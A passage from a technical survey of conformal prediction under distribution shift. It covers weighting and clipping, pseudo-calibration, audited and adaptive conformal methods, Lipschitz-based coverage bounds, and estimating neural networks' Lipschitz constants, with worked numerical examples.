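The weighted guarantee, like the ordinary one, holds on average over calibration sets. With continuous scores and large calibration sets, true coverage falls below the target for about half of those sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) reports simulations with 2,000 calibration examples in which the miss rate exceeded its limit in about half of 1,000 trials.

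The remedy is to aim for coverage higher than 1−α. Pournaderi calculates how much higher when the weights are known, using an example in which a rare group makes up 0.05% of the calibration distribution but about 1% of the test distribution. The rare group has a weight of about 21, and everyone else has a weight of 0.99. In an analysis based on the largest weight, 20,000 calibration examples count as about 950, even though only about one test case in a hundred comes from the rare group.

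Pournaderi's bound replaces the largest weight with the average weight among the fraction α of test cases that have the largest weights. For α = 0.05 this average is 5.2, which gives an effective size of about 3,800. The rule of thumb gives about 16,700, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the examples with large weights also have high scores. That is the worst case for the threshold, and it is plausible because a model often does badly on groups that were rare in its training data.

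In this example, someone who wants 95% coverage from at least 19 in 20 calibration sets must aim for about 97.8% with 2,000 calibration examples, or 95.9% with 20,000. The calculation also uses the average of the largest weights, which takes a large unlabelled sample to estimate. Half of a 10,000-input sample from P would contain only 2.5 members of the rare group on average.

### Clipping large weights

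Another response to extreme weights is to cap them at some level B. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, show that this introduces an error whose size the user can estimate. Correct weights average exactly one over P, so the weight lost to clipping is

Δ = 1 − E[min(w(X), B)],

where the average E is over inputs from P. If the clipped weights average 0.992, then Δ is 0.008, and raising the coverage target by 0.8 percentage points compensates for it. A further small allowance covers errors in estimation.

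Clipping the rare group's weight of 21 to 5 loses exactly this 0.008 and cuts the largest weight by three quarters. Clipping at 1 loses the total variation distance between the two input distributions, which is about 0.01 here. Clipping therefore loses little when a shift is extreme for a few inputs and absent for the rest.

Wang and Goel cap the weights during estimation, by finding the clipped function w that minimises the average of w²/2 over calibration inputs minus the average of w over new inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues capped their random forest weights only after fitting, which leaves the fit itself sensitive to extreme values. With Wang and Goel's method, the number of examples needed for the guarantee depends on B and on the complexity of the functions considered, however large the true weights are. But the optimisation problem is harder and can lose the convexity that makes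 simple ratio models easy to fit. In tests on synthetic data and the iWildCam photographs, clipping gave steadier coverage than ordinary weighting when some weights were very large.

A low cap B on the weights enlarges the prediction sets because the coverage target has to rise, while a high cap leaves the threshold unstable. The best cap depends on the amount of calibration data. In the rare-group example, Pournaderi's criterion gives a cap of 5 with 2,000 calibration examples, 10 with 5,000, and no clipping with 20,000. The criterion uses only the weights, so the user can choose B before seeing any calibration labels without weakening the guarantee.

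### Letting the classifier label the new inputs

Pseudo-calibration suits a different kind of shift, in which each class keeps its frequency but changes its appearance, as when a new camera adds noise to every photograph. Siahkali and colleagues set the threshold from the scores of the classifier's top labels for the new inputs. A label's score is the highest raw output among the other labels minus its own raw output, so it is negative for the top label and positive for all the others.

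Their guarantee is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − L − k·W.

Here L is the classifier's average ramp loss on P. The ramp loss is 1 when the predicted label is wrong, 0 when it is correct and leads the runner-up by at least 1, and between 0 and 1 when it is correct by a smaller margin. The score has Lipschitz constant k, and W is the average over classes of the W₁ distance between the class's old and new input distributions.

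The new inputs are exchangeable with each other, so the sets contain the top label with probability at least 1−α. A set can miss the true label only if it misses the top label or the top label is wrong. The classifier's error rate on Q is at most its ramp loss on Q, which exceeds L by at most k·W because the ramp loss changes by at most k per unit of distance. Coverage is therefore at least 1−α−L−k·W, which is 60% when α = 0.2, L = 0.1, k = 2 and W = 0.05.

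The bound shows that the method needs a classifier that was accurate on the old data, a smooth score and a small shift. Even then, coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy on the new data. Only top labels have negative scores, so a finite threshold admits at most one label.

To get past this ceiling, Siahkali and colleagues replace the top label with a random one wherever the classifier is too uncertain. Random labels tend to have higher scores, which raises the threshold. They use labelled data from P to set the cutoff for "too uncertain", choosing the most permissive value that still gives the target coverage there. They prove that this method never covers less than always using the top label, but they don't prove that it reaches the target coverage.

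The table gives their results for an 80% target at the mildest and strongest shifts they report. The last column is the average set size after calibrating on true labels from the shifted data.

| Data | Old threshold | Top labels | Tuned | Tuned set size | Size needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mild | 72.1% | 78.4% | 90.1% | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| MNIST, strong | 23.9% | 33.4% | 52.5% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
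| CIFAR-10, mild | 75.9% | 70.0% | 90.1% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, strong | 30.0% | 29.1% | 78.4% | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-100, mild | 75.4% | 42.0% | 93.1% | 15.2 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100, strong | 56.0% | 26.4% | 86.1% | 24.6 | 17.1 |

Plain pseudo-calibration beats the old threshold only on MNIST, whose digits are the easiest to classify. In further tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, pseudo-calibration likewise helped over a wider range of shifts when the classifier had a lower loss on the old data. The tuned version is far better, but it misses the target in both directions. On mildly shifted CIFAR-100 images its sets are more than twice as large as necessary, while on strongly shifted digits it covers barely half the true labels. A user without labels from the new data can't tell which of these cases applies.

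### A small labelled sample

The simplest way to use labelled examples from Q is to discard the old calibration set and compute the threshold from the new examples. This restores the full guarantee after any kind of shift, including concept shift. With 199 labelled examples and a 90% target, true coverage varies across calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points.

Coverage can still be uneven across inputs after recalibration. The old model is often just as confident on the inputs it now gets wrong, so the prediction sets for those inputs are too small, and larger sets elsewhere bring average coverage up to the target. Retraining the model would help, but a few hundred labeled examples are rarely enough for a large network. Zhou and colleagues propose audited conformal prediction, which uses the labels for an easier task than retraining.

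1. Split the labelled examples from Q at random into two parts.
2. On the first part, train an audit model to predict whether the old model's top label is right. It can use the input, the old model's probabilities and its internal features.
3. Revise the old model's probabilities with the audit model's estimate.
4. Compute the threshold on the second part in the usual way.

Step 3 is simple with two classes. Suppose the old model gives "tumour" a probability of 0.98, but the audit model estimates only a 0.6 chance that this label is right. The revised probabilities are then 0.6 for "tumour" and 0.4 for "no tumour". If the score is 1 − p, the two scores change from 0.02 and 0.98 to 0.40 and 0.60, so a threshold of 0.7 would now admit both answers. A poor audit model makes the sets less useful but doesn't invalidate the average guarantee, because the second part is still exchangeable with future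 cases.

A stricter version guarantees coverage separately for inputs that the audit model classifies as reliable and those it classifies as unreliable. For inputs that truly are unreliable, the guaranteed coverage drops by (1+α) times the probability that the audit model misclassifies an input, divided by the proportion of inputs that are truly unreliable. If 10% of inputs are truly unreliable and the audit model misclassifies 1% of all inputs, the drop at α = 0.1 is at most 11 percentage points.

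Zhou and colleagues used 200 to 2,000 labelled examples to test the method on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting tumours. The old model was trained on images from one hospital, and 10% of the test images came from another. Every method reached 90% average coverage, since all were calibrated on the new distribution. Ordinary conformal prediction covered less than 90% of the images where the old model was unreliable, and retraining produced unnecessarily large sets. The audited sets covered the unreliable images better and were about as small on average as the ordinary ones. Results were similar on CIFAR-10 when a tenth of the images had low contrast. Most of the data in both tests is unshifted, which is when knowing where the old model fails is most valuable. With very few labels, the split leaves too little data to train a good audit model.

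### Labels that keep arriving

A forecaster of tomorrow's electricity demand learns the true answer a day later. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use such answers to correct the threshold continually. Their method keeps a working error rate α(t), builds each set with the threshold for that rate, and then updates it:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

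where err(t) is 1 if the set at time t missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which enlarges the next set. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If α(t) falls below 0, the set includes every answer and can't miss, so the rate rises again. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. The rate therefore always stays between −γ and 1+γ. Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the total of all the α − err(t) equals the overall change in α(t) divided by γ. Since that change is limited,

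|average of err(t) − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1−α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ).

With α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 steps it is 0.181, which allows any miss rate up to 28.1%. After 10,000 steps it is 0.018, so the miss rate must be between 8.2% and 11.8%. A step size of 0.05 would reduce the bound to 0.019 after only 1,000 steps, but starting from a working rate of 0.1, three misses in a row would then make the prediction set include every answer.

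Over short periods, the method did much better in practice than its bound guarantees. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over two-year windows. With a fixed error rate of 0.1, coverage clearly missed the 90% target on four of the stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain. They also predicted votes in about 3,000 counties in the 2020 US presidential election, as if the results arrived from east to west. Coverage with the fixed rate dropped whenever the count reached a new time zone, while the adaptive method's coverage again stayed near 90%.

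The choice of score still matters. For the stocks, Gibbs and Candès divided each prediction error by the predicted volatility, which kept the scores fairly stable over time. When they used the undivided error, the adaptive method's coverage swung much further from 90%. The method also needs each answer before the next prediction, and they leave open how to handle answers that arrive late or in large batches.

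None of this guarantees anything about the next prediction. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) points out that a procedure can achieve perfect long-run coverage with sets that are always either empty or all-inclusive. Adaptive conformal inference behaves this way if a shift puts every new score above all the calibration scores and the calibration scores are not updated. With α = 0.1, it settles into a cycle of nine sets that include every answer followed by one that misses, so the miss rate is 10% even though none of the sets is useful.

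Stronger guarantees require assumptions about the drift. Gibbs and Candès model the environment as a stationary random process and bound the average squared gap between coverage and its target at a single step. Even with accurate thresholds and no drift, their bound at γ = 0.005 allows a typical gap of about five percentage points. Faster drift calls for a larger γ, which makes the threshold more volatile.

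Liang and colleagues assume that the examples are independent and that the score function comes from separate data. Their method keeps a threshold until recent coverage differs from its target by more than chance would explain, then discards the old calibration scores and starts again. If the distribution changes abruptly N times in T steps, the per-step coverage gap, averaged over all steps, shrinks in proportion to √((N+1)/T), apart from logarithmic factors. They prove that no method based on past scores can improve on this rate. The result limits only the average gap, and the gap is largest just after a change, before enough misses have accumulated to reveal the change.

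### With no data from the new distribution

Weighting inputs, pseudo-labeling images and counting misses all require data from the new distribution, so they can't be used when the threshold must be set before deployment. Separate thresholds for known groups or classes can still be set then, because they need only the old data, and they protect against changes in the proportions of those groups or classes.

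Handling changes to the inputs themselves requires an assumption about the size of those changes, for example that no input moves further than ε. The score of the true answer can then rise by at most kε, where k is the score's Lipschitz constant and can be found from the model alone. There is no equivalent limit for concept shift.

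## Bounding the loss of coverage with the Lipschitz constant

If the scores rise by up to kε, coverage can fall by an amount that depends on how many scores are close enough to the threshold to cross it. Two theorems bound this loss. One uses the average distance that the data move, and the other uses the largest distance but allows a few examples to change completely.

### A bound from the average displacement

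Let W be the W₁ distance between the inputs under P and the inputs under Q. Suppose the relation between input and answer stays the same, and the true answer's score changes by at most k per unit of distance between inputs. Xu and colleagues prove that

|coverage gap| ≤ √(2·M·k·W),

where M is again the greatest density of the calibration scores. The proof first goes from inputs to scores.

1. Pair the old inputs with the new ones in the way that gives the least average distance, W.
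2. The two scores in a pair differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs, so the average difference in score is at most kW.
3. The W₁ distance between the two score distributions is the average difference under the best pairing of scores. Pairing by inputs may not be the best, so the distance is at most kW.

The rest of the proof uses the shift in scores to bound the loss of coverage. It relies on a known inequality, which holds because W₁ is the area between the two cumulative curves. Suppose coverage at the threshold q falls by g.

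1. Move from q down to a slightly lower threshold, q − u. F_P falls by at most M·u, because its slope is never more than M. F_Q can't rise, because cumulative curves never rise from right to left.
2. The gap at q − u is therefore at least g − M·u, which stays positive until u reaches g/M.
3. The area between the curves is then at least that of a triangle with height g and base g/M, which is g²/(2M).
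4. This area is at most kW, so g² ≤ 2MkW.

If coverage rises, the same triangle lies to the right of q. Only the calibration scores need a bounded density, so the new scores can have any distribution.

The bound is proportional to the square root of k, so halving k lowers it by only 29%, and k must be four times smaller to cut it in half. The bound of Correia and Louizos on the gap averaged over all values of α has no square root, because a shift that concentrates its effect on one threshold has little effect at the others.

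### A bound from the largest displacement

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift with two numbers. The global parameter ρ limits the fraction of examples that can change arbitrarily, and the local parameter ε limits how far the rest can move. For example, ε covers noise on every photograph, and ρ covers a few corrupted files.

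A shift fits the pair (ε, ρ) if the examples from P can be matched with the examples from Q so that at most a fraction ρ of the matched pairs are more than ε apart. The condition doesn't restrict which examples are replaced or the direction in which the others move, so it includes the most damaging choices. With ε = 0, it limits the total variation distance between P and Q to ρ, and with ρ = 0, it limits the W∞ distance to ε. Unlike the weighting methods of the previous section, this description doesn't require P and Q to overlap, so it can describe a shift that adds fog to every photograph.

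For any such shift,

coverage on Q ≥ F_P(q − kε) − ρ.

The proof is short.

1. Match the examples as above, and call a pair close if its members are at most ε apart.
2. In a close pair, the scores differ by at most kε. If the old example scores at most q − kε, the new one scores at most q, and its prediction set contains the true answer.
3. The old example scores at most q − kε with probability F_P(q − kε). Pairs that aren't close account for at most ρ of this, and the rest is a lower limit on coverage.

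This bound is the best possible given only the calibration scores, k, ε and ρ, because some shifts of the scores reach it. If every score rises by kε, a fraction F_P(q − kε) of them remains at or below q. Moving the scores of a fraction ρ of the examples from below q to above it then lowers coverage to the bound. Aolaritei and colleagues use a similar construction to get arbitrarily close to the bound.

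That construction moves scores directly, however, and no shift of the inputs may have the same effect. The constant k is the score's steepest slope anywhere, including regions where data never occur, and Aolaritei and colleagues found the resulting bound rather loose in their experiments. Suppose the calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, q = 0.9, and inputs can move by up to ε = 0.05. Suppose also that such a move can raise the score by 0.2 for one input in a hundred but by only 0.01 for the others. Then k must be at least 4, and k = 4 gives a coverage bound of 0.70. Counting the one input in a hundred under ρ instead gives F_P(0.89) − 0.01 = 0.88.

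### One example through both bounds

For the same evenly spread scores, M = 1 and coverage before the shift is 0.90. The table shows the lowest coverage each bound allows when ρ = 0 and ε = W = 0.05.

| k | Largest rise in a score, kε | Bound from ε and ρ | Bound from W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.27 |

For k = 1, the calculations are 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 and 0.9 − √(2 × 0.05) = 0.58.

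The bound from W is lower because an average displacement of 0.05 permits a shift that leaves most examples alone and moves the rest much further. With k = 1, the most damaging such shift leaves every score below 0.58 in place and lifts all those between 0.58 and 0.90 to just above 0.90. These scores make up 0.32 of the total and rise by 0.16 on average, so the average rise over all scores is 0.05. Coverage falls to 0.58, which equals the bound, so a more careful proof could not raise it. The lowest of the lifted scores rises by 0.32, which is impossible if no example moves further than 0.05.

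Small losses are therefore much harder to guarantee from an average. To guarantee a loss of at most one percentage point in this example, kε must be at most 0.01, while kW must be at most 0.00005.

A limit on the average can be turned into values of ε and ρ. If the average displacement is W, at most a fraction W/ε of the examples can move further than ε, since otherwise they alone would push the average above W. (This is Markov's inequality.) Setting ρ = W/ε gives

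coverage on Q ≥ F_P(q − kε) − W/ε for every ε above 0.

With uniformly distributed scores, k = 1 and W = 0.05, the best choice is ε = 0.22, which gives a lower bound of 0.45 on coverage. This is weaker than the bound of 0.58, but it doesn't require a limit on the density of the scores. The user can try many values of ε and keep the highest bound.

The pair (ε, ρ) is most useful for shifts that combine small changes with large ones. The next table gives three bounds for the changes used to compare distances in the opening section, and for a mixture of two of those changes. The scores are again evenly spread, with k = 1 and q = 0.9.

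| Change to the inputs | From total variation | From W | From ε and ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything moves by 0.01 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Half moves by 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| One hundredth moves by 100 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |
| One hundredth moves by 100, the rest by 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |

Under total variation distance, every example in the last row has changed, and the few that moved by 100 dominate the average displacement. Setting ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.01 lowers the guaranteed coverage by one percentage point for each. However, the user must supply both numbers, and several pairs can describe the same shift. In the second row, ε = 0 and ρ = 0.5 would also be correct but would guarantee coverage of only 0.40.

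### Multiplying the score by a constant

A small k means nothing by itself, because changing the units of the score can make k small. Multiplying every score by a positive constant c also multiplies the threshold q by c, so the same answers satisfy s(x, y) ≤ q as before and the prediction sets don't change.

Multiplying the scores by a positive constant c changes the Lipschitz constant from k to ck. It also spreads the scores over a range c times as wide, so their greatest density falls from M to M/c. The product M·k in the bound from W therefore stays the same. The bound from ε and ρ doesn't change either, because the share of rescaled scores at or below cq − ckε equals the share of original scores at or below q − kε.

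In the example with k = 4, dividing the scores by 10 reduces k to 0.4. The scores now lie between 0 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.09, and a displacement of 0.05 can raise a score by 0.02. Since 70% of the scores are at or below 0.07, the guaranteed coverage is still 0.70.

Training can have the same effect, though it is harder to notice. If a smoother model halves k but also halves the distances between scores, the density of the scores doubles and the bound on the loss of coverage does not improve. Training improves the bound only if it increases the spacing between scores near the threshold relative to k. Comparing two models by k alone is therefore misleading unless their scores have similar spreads.

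Changing the score other than by multiplying it by a constant can change the bound without changing the sets, as with the scores 1 − p and −log p from the opening section. Suppose the network's raw outputs never move further than its input in Euclidean distance. Then the Lipschitz constant is at most √2/4 (about 0.35) for 1 − p and at most √2 (about 1.41) for −log p. The table shows the probability the network must assign to the true label on the original input to guarantee that the prediction set contains that label after the input moves by ε = 0.1.

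| Probability needed without a shift | Needed according to 1 − p | Needed according to −log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.135 | 0.115 |
| 0.20 | 0.235 | 0.230 |
| 0.50 | 0.535 | 0.576 |

The logarithmic score gives a better guarantee than the score 1 − p when the threshold admits improbable labels, and a worse one when the threshold is strict. Both guarantees are valid for the same prediction sets, so the user can compute both and keep the better one.

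### Counting the scores near the threshold

With ρ = 0, the largest possible loss of coverage is

F_P(q) − F_P(q − kε),

which is the share of calibration scores in a band of width kε just below the threshold. Scores above the band were already outside the prediction set's limit, and scores below the band can't rise far enough to cross it. The user can count the scores in the band before deployment, without any data from Q.

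For example, if 30 of 1,000 calibration scores lie in the band, the shift can lower coverage by about three percentage points. Counting is safest with labelled examples from P that were not used to set q. The standard error of this estimate is then about half a percentage point.

The possible loss of coverage depends on the band's location as well as its width. Suppose an accurate classifier has 80% of its calibration scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 and the other 20% spread evenly between 0.1 and 1. With k = 1 and ε = 0.01, the band is 0.01 wide for every coverage target. At a 90% target, the threshold is 0.55, where scores are sparse, and the band holds 0.22% of them. At a 75% target, the threshold is about 0.094, where scores are dense, and the band holds 8%. The same model under the same shift could lose 36 times as much coverage at the lower target.

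This example also shows why the bound from W can be far too pessimistic when M is the greatest density over all scores. That density is 8, among the low scores, so for W = 0.01 the bound allows a loss of 40 points at the 90% target. But the triangle in the proof only covers thresholds a little below q, where the density is 0.22. Using 0.22 as M lowers the largest loss the bound allows to 6.7 points. This is valid because the base of the triangle, 0.30, fits inside the sparse region.

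### When the answers change

Both proofs compare the score of an old example with the score of a new one, so they must account for differences in the answers as well as the inputs. Aolaritei and colleagues define k over inputs and answers together, a definition that suits numerical answers better than labels.

In classification, changing a label can change the score sharply even when the input stays the same. If a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and "dog" 0.05, changing an image's true label from cat to dog raises 1 − p from 0.05 to 0.95. Numbering the classes doesn't give a meaningful distance between labels, because the numbers depend only on the order in which someone listed the classes. The natural solution is to treat examples with different labels as infinitely far apart. Then k describes only changes in the input, and every changed label counts towards ρ. Aolaritei and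 colleagues do this when they simulate labelling errors, setting ρ to the fraction of test labels they replace. If one label in twenty changes, the guarantee drops by five percentage points, however smooth the model is.

Numerical answers can move a little. The absolute residual |y − f(x)| changes by at most one unit for each unit of change in y, so if inputs move by at most ε and answers by at most δ, then

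coverage on Q ≥ F_P(q − kε − δ) − ρ.

This limits the loss of coverage under concept shift, but only if we can say how far the answers will move. In the house-price example, where q was £20,000, a £2,000 rise in every price can reduce coverage by at most the share of flats whose prediction errors were between £18,000 and £20,000. A £30,000 rise makes q − δ negative, so the bound gives no guarantee. A smoother model would reduce k but would not change δ.

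Under covariate shift, each new input comes with its own answer, so k in the bound from W depends on the true relation between input and answer as well as on the model. Xu and colleagues define k as the Lipschitz constant of |f(x) − y_P(x)|, where y_P(x) is the answer to input x under P. Suppose a model predicts £200,000 for every flat, while true prices rise by £4,000 per square metre. The model's own Lipschitz constant is zero, but its error can change by £4,000 per square metre, so k is 4,000.

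In general, this k is at most the sum of the model's constant and the constant of the true relation. The model's constant is enough when a perturbed input keeps its original label, as with an altered photograph of a road sign. For classification under covariate shift, there may be no finite k, because two almost identical photographs can have different true labels. If the classifier assigns "cat" a probability of 90% for both, their scores are 0.1 and 0.9.

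### The factor for concept shift

Xu and colleagues extend their bound to shifts that change the inputs and the relation at once. They go from the old scores to the new ones by way of an intermediate case, in which the new inputs still have the answers that the old relation would give them. The distance from the old scores to the intermediate ones is at most kW, by the argument above. For the remaining distance they use a second factor, η, to get

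|coverage gap| ≤ √(2·M·(k·W + η·D)).

Here D is the W₁ distance between the answers that the new inputs would have had under the old relation and the answers they have now. With y_Q(x) for the answer under Q, and s_P(x) and s_Q(x) for the scores of the old and new answers to x, the factor is

η = max |s_P(x) − s_Q(x′)| / |y_P(x) − y_Q(x′)|,

where the maximum runs over all pairs of inputs x and x′. Xu and colleagues describe η as a property of the model that training could reduce, like k.

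But η is infinite in many ordinary cases. Suppose a flat of 50 square metres sold for £200,000 last year, and after a rise in prices a flat of 40 square metres sells for £200,000 this year. A model fitted to last year's prices predicts £200,000 for the larger flat and £160,000 for the smaller. Its errors are zero and £40,000, so the numerator is £40,000, but the denominator is zero because the two prices are equal. This happens whenever two inputs have the same answer but the model's error is larger on one than on the other, even if the relation between inputs and answers hasn't changed.

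Redefining η would not solve the problem, because D can be zero even when the scores have changed a great deal. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the relation between input and answer changes so that the answer is 1 − x instead of x. The answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both cases, so D = 0. But the average error of a model that predicts x rises from 0 to 0.5, and no finite multiple of D can account for that increase.

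The bound does hold with a different measure of concept shift, namely the average change in the answer to the same input. When the answer to x changes from y_P(x) to y_Q(x), the absolute residual changes by at most |y_P(x) − y_Q(x)|. This gives

|coverage gap| ≤ √(2·M·(k·W + E|y_P(x) − y_Q(x)|)),

where E is the average over inputs from Q. In the reversed example, the new term is 0.5, which is exactly how far the scores moved. The measure is harder to obtain than D, since it requires the old and new answers to the same inputs, while D compares only two overall distributions of answers. The training method of Xu and colleagues doesn't depend on η, because it works on the distance between score distributions directly.

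### Ties, density and continuity

The bound from W is uninformative unless the density of the scores is limited. Suppose every calibration score is 0.5, so that q = 0.5 and coverage is 100%. If every test score rises to 0.501, coverage falls to zero. M is infinite here, so the bound correctly allows a total loss of coverage. The bound from ε and ρ does not require the scores to have a density. It also allows a total loss in this example, because no calibration score is at or below 0.5 − kε.

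Ties far from the threshold are harmless but still make M infinite. For example, many classifiers give some easy photographs a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, so these photographs all have a score of exactly zero. Using only the density just below q avoids this problem. Another option is to add random noise to the scores. Uniform noise over an interval of width 0.01 limits M to 100, but with k = 1, the bound then rules out a loss of 100 points only if W is below 0.005.

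An analyst also has to estimate the density by smoothing the calibration scores into a curve, because a finite set of points has no density of its own. Less smoothing gives a higher peak. Counting the scores in a band does not require choosing how much to smooth.

The density requirement becomes stricter when the goal is coverage for each input. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) applies the same square-root bound at each input x, using the distance between the old and new scores at that x. M must then limit the density of the scores at every input, including those that the model predicts best. If the residuals at one input are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, M must be at least 100 for every input. The relevant Lipschitz constant also differs, because it measures how fast the score changes with the answer while the input stays fixed. For the absolute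 residual, this constant is 1 for any model.

Both bounds require a finite k, which continuity does not guarantee. In the February 2025 preprint, Aolaritei and colleagues remark that the condition holds trivially if the score is continuous and the examples come from a compact set (here, a closed and bounded one). The score √x, for x between 0 and 1, is a counterexample. It is continuous, but moving x from 0 to 0.0001 raises the score by 0.01, which is 100 times the distance. If x moves from 0 to only 0.00000001, the ratio is 10,000, and it grows without limit as x approaches zero.

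The remark doesn't affect their theorem, which assumes a Lipschitz constant. A score with a continuous derivative on a closed, bounded and convex set has a finite constant. So does any network built from a finite number of linear pieces, as many image classifiers are, though the constant may be very large.

The bound can be adapted to a score with no finite k, because the proof uses kε only as a limit on how much the score can change within a distance of ε. Any other valid limit can replace it. The square-root score can change by at most √ε, so with evenly spread scores, q = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0, guaranteed coverage is 0.9 − √0.05 ≈ 0.68.

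The values of k and ε must also use the same measure of distance. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Changing each by 0.01 moves the photograph by 0.01 if distance means the largest single change, but by 3.9 in Euclidean distance. With k = 1 in Euclidean distance, the bound allows the score to rise by 3.9. The score 1 − p never exceeds 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing for this change, which a person might not notice. With a threshold of 0.9, the Euclidean constant of 1 − p would have to be below 0.9/3.9, or about 0.23, for the bound to guarantee anything.

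## Finding the Lipschitz constant of an existing model

The bounds in the previous section depend on k, which has to be computed or estimated for a trained network. Some methods give an upper bound on k, which keeps the coverage guarantee valid but makes it weaker than necessary if the bound is too high. Others give an estimate that may be too low, in which case the guarantee can fail.

### Separating the network from the score

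Most scores involve two steps. The network turns the input into raw outputs, one for each possible answer, and a formula turns these into a score. If the network has constant k_net and the formula has constant k_score, then

k ≤ k_net · k_score,

because moving the input by ε moves the raw outputs by at most k_net·ε, and the formula multiplies that by at most k_score. Massena and colleagues use this split with the score

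s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((f_y(x) − b)/T),

where f_y(x) is the raw output for answer y, b is an offset, T is a positive number known as the temperature, and sigmoid(u) = 1/(1+e⁻ᵘ). The constant of this formula is 1/(4T):

1. The slope of the sigmoid at u is sigmoid(u) · (1 − sigmoid(u)). Two numbers that add up to 1 have their largest product when both are ½, so the slope is at most ¼.
2. Dividing by T makes u change 1/T times as fast as the raw output.
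3. The slopes multiply, which gives at most 1/(4T).

The Lipschitz constant of the score with respect to the raw output is 0.25 for T = 1 and 2.5 for T = 0.1, but the score changes this fast only where it equals 0.5. For example, with T = 1, b = 0 and a raw output of 4, the score is 0.018. If the raw output falls by 1, the score rises to 0.047, whereas the upper bound from the constant is 0.268. Lowering the raw output by k_net·ε and then applying the formula therefore gives a tighter bound.

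### Multiplying the layers

The network's constant is much harder to find. Massena and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Virmaux and Scaman that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for every network. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged (on) and turn a negative one into zero (off). With a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear and its slope is easy to compute. But the constant is the steepest slope among all the patterns that inputs can produce, and 100 units have more than 10³⁰ on–off patterns to consider.

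An upper bound is easy to get. The norm of a layer is the most it can stretch a vector, and ReLU units never increase the distance between two vectors, so the product of the layers' norms is at least the network's constant. Take a network with two inputs and three layers:

- The first layer multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 1, so its norm is 3.
- The second layer multiplies the first number by 0.5 and the second by 2, so its norm is 2.
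- The third layer adds the two numbers, so its norm is √2.

ReLU units follow the first two layers. The product of the norms is 6√2, or about 8.49. But when both inputs are positive, the output is 1.5x₁ + 2x₂, whose steepest slope is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. Otherwise, at least one of the two terms drops out, so the true Lipschitz constant is 2.5.

The product is 3.4 times too high because no input gets the largest stretch at both layers. The first layer stretches x₁ most, and the second stretches x₂ most. With evenly spread scores, q = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and a score formula with constant 1, the true constant guarantees coverage of 0.775, while the product guarantees only 0.476. The excess also compounds with depth, so if each layer inflates the product by 50%, the product for 20 layers is over 3,000 times too high.

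Multiplying the matrices together before taking the norm would give 2.5 in this example, but the result isn't a valid bound in general. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its two matrices multiply to zero, so this method would give a bound of 0. The product of the norms is √2 × √2 = 2, which is a valid bound, though twice the true constant.

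### Semidefinite bounds

A tighter bound accounts for how the layers fit together. If the input to a ReLU unit changes by u, its output changes by some v between 0 and u, so v(u − v) ≥ 0. In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP, which finds the smallest k it can prove from one such inequality per unit. It solves a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices that standard software can handle.

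This method gives the exact constants for the three-layer network (2.5) and the absolute value (1). In general it gives only an upper bound, because the inequalities leave out some of what is known about ReLU units. The matrix has a row for every unit, so computing time and memory grow steeply with the size of the network. Massena and colleagues consider the available upper bounds for ordinary networks very loose, and instead use networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant.

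### Why standard attention has no global constant

Transformers use attention, which replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items. The weights grow exponentially with the products between items, so the slope has no upper limit.

For a simplified example without the matrices that a real transformer learns, suppose the items are the numbers 0, a and −a. All three have equal weight in the first item's output, so that output is 0. If the first item moves slightly away from 0, its output moves (2a² + 1)/3 times as far. This factor is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, and it grows without limit as a increases.

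Pixel values have a limited range, so an image transformer can still have a finite Lipschitz constant over all possible images. This constant may be too large to be useful, and multiplying the norms of the weight matrices doesn't give a valid bound on it.

### Bounds around each input

A guarantee for one photograph requires only bounds on the score within ε of that photograph, not a Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini et al., 2024) presents a method, VRCP, that computes these bounds with neural network verifiers, which are programs that prove bounds on a network's output over a region of inputs.

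One of these verifiers, CROWN, encloses each ReLU unit between two straight lines. If x lies between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU(x) is at most (x+1)/2 and at least ax, for any a from 0 to 1. Combining these lines layer by layer gives one linear function above the network's output and another below it. A simple formula gives the largest and smallest values of a linear function within a distance ε of the input.

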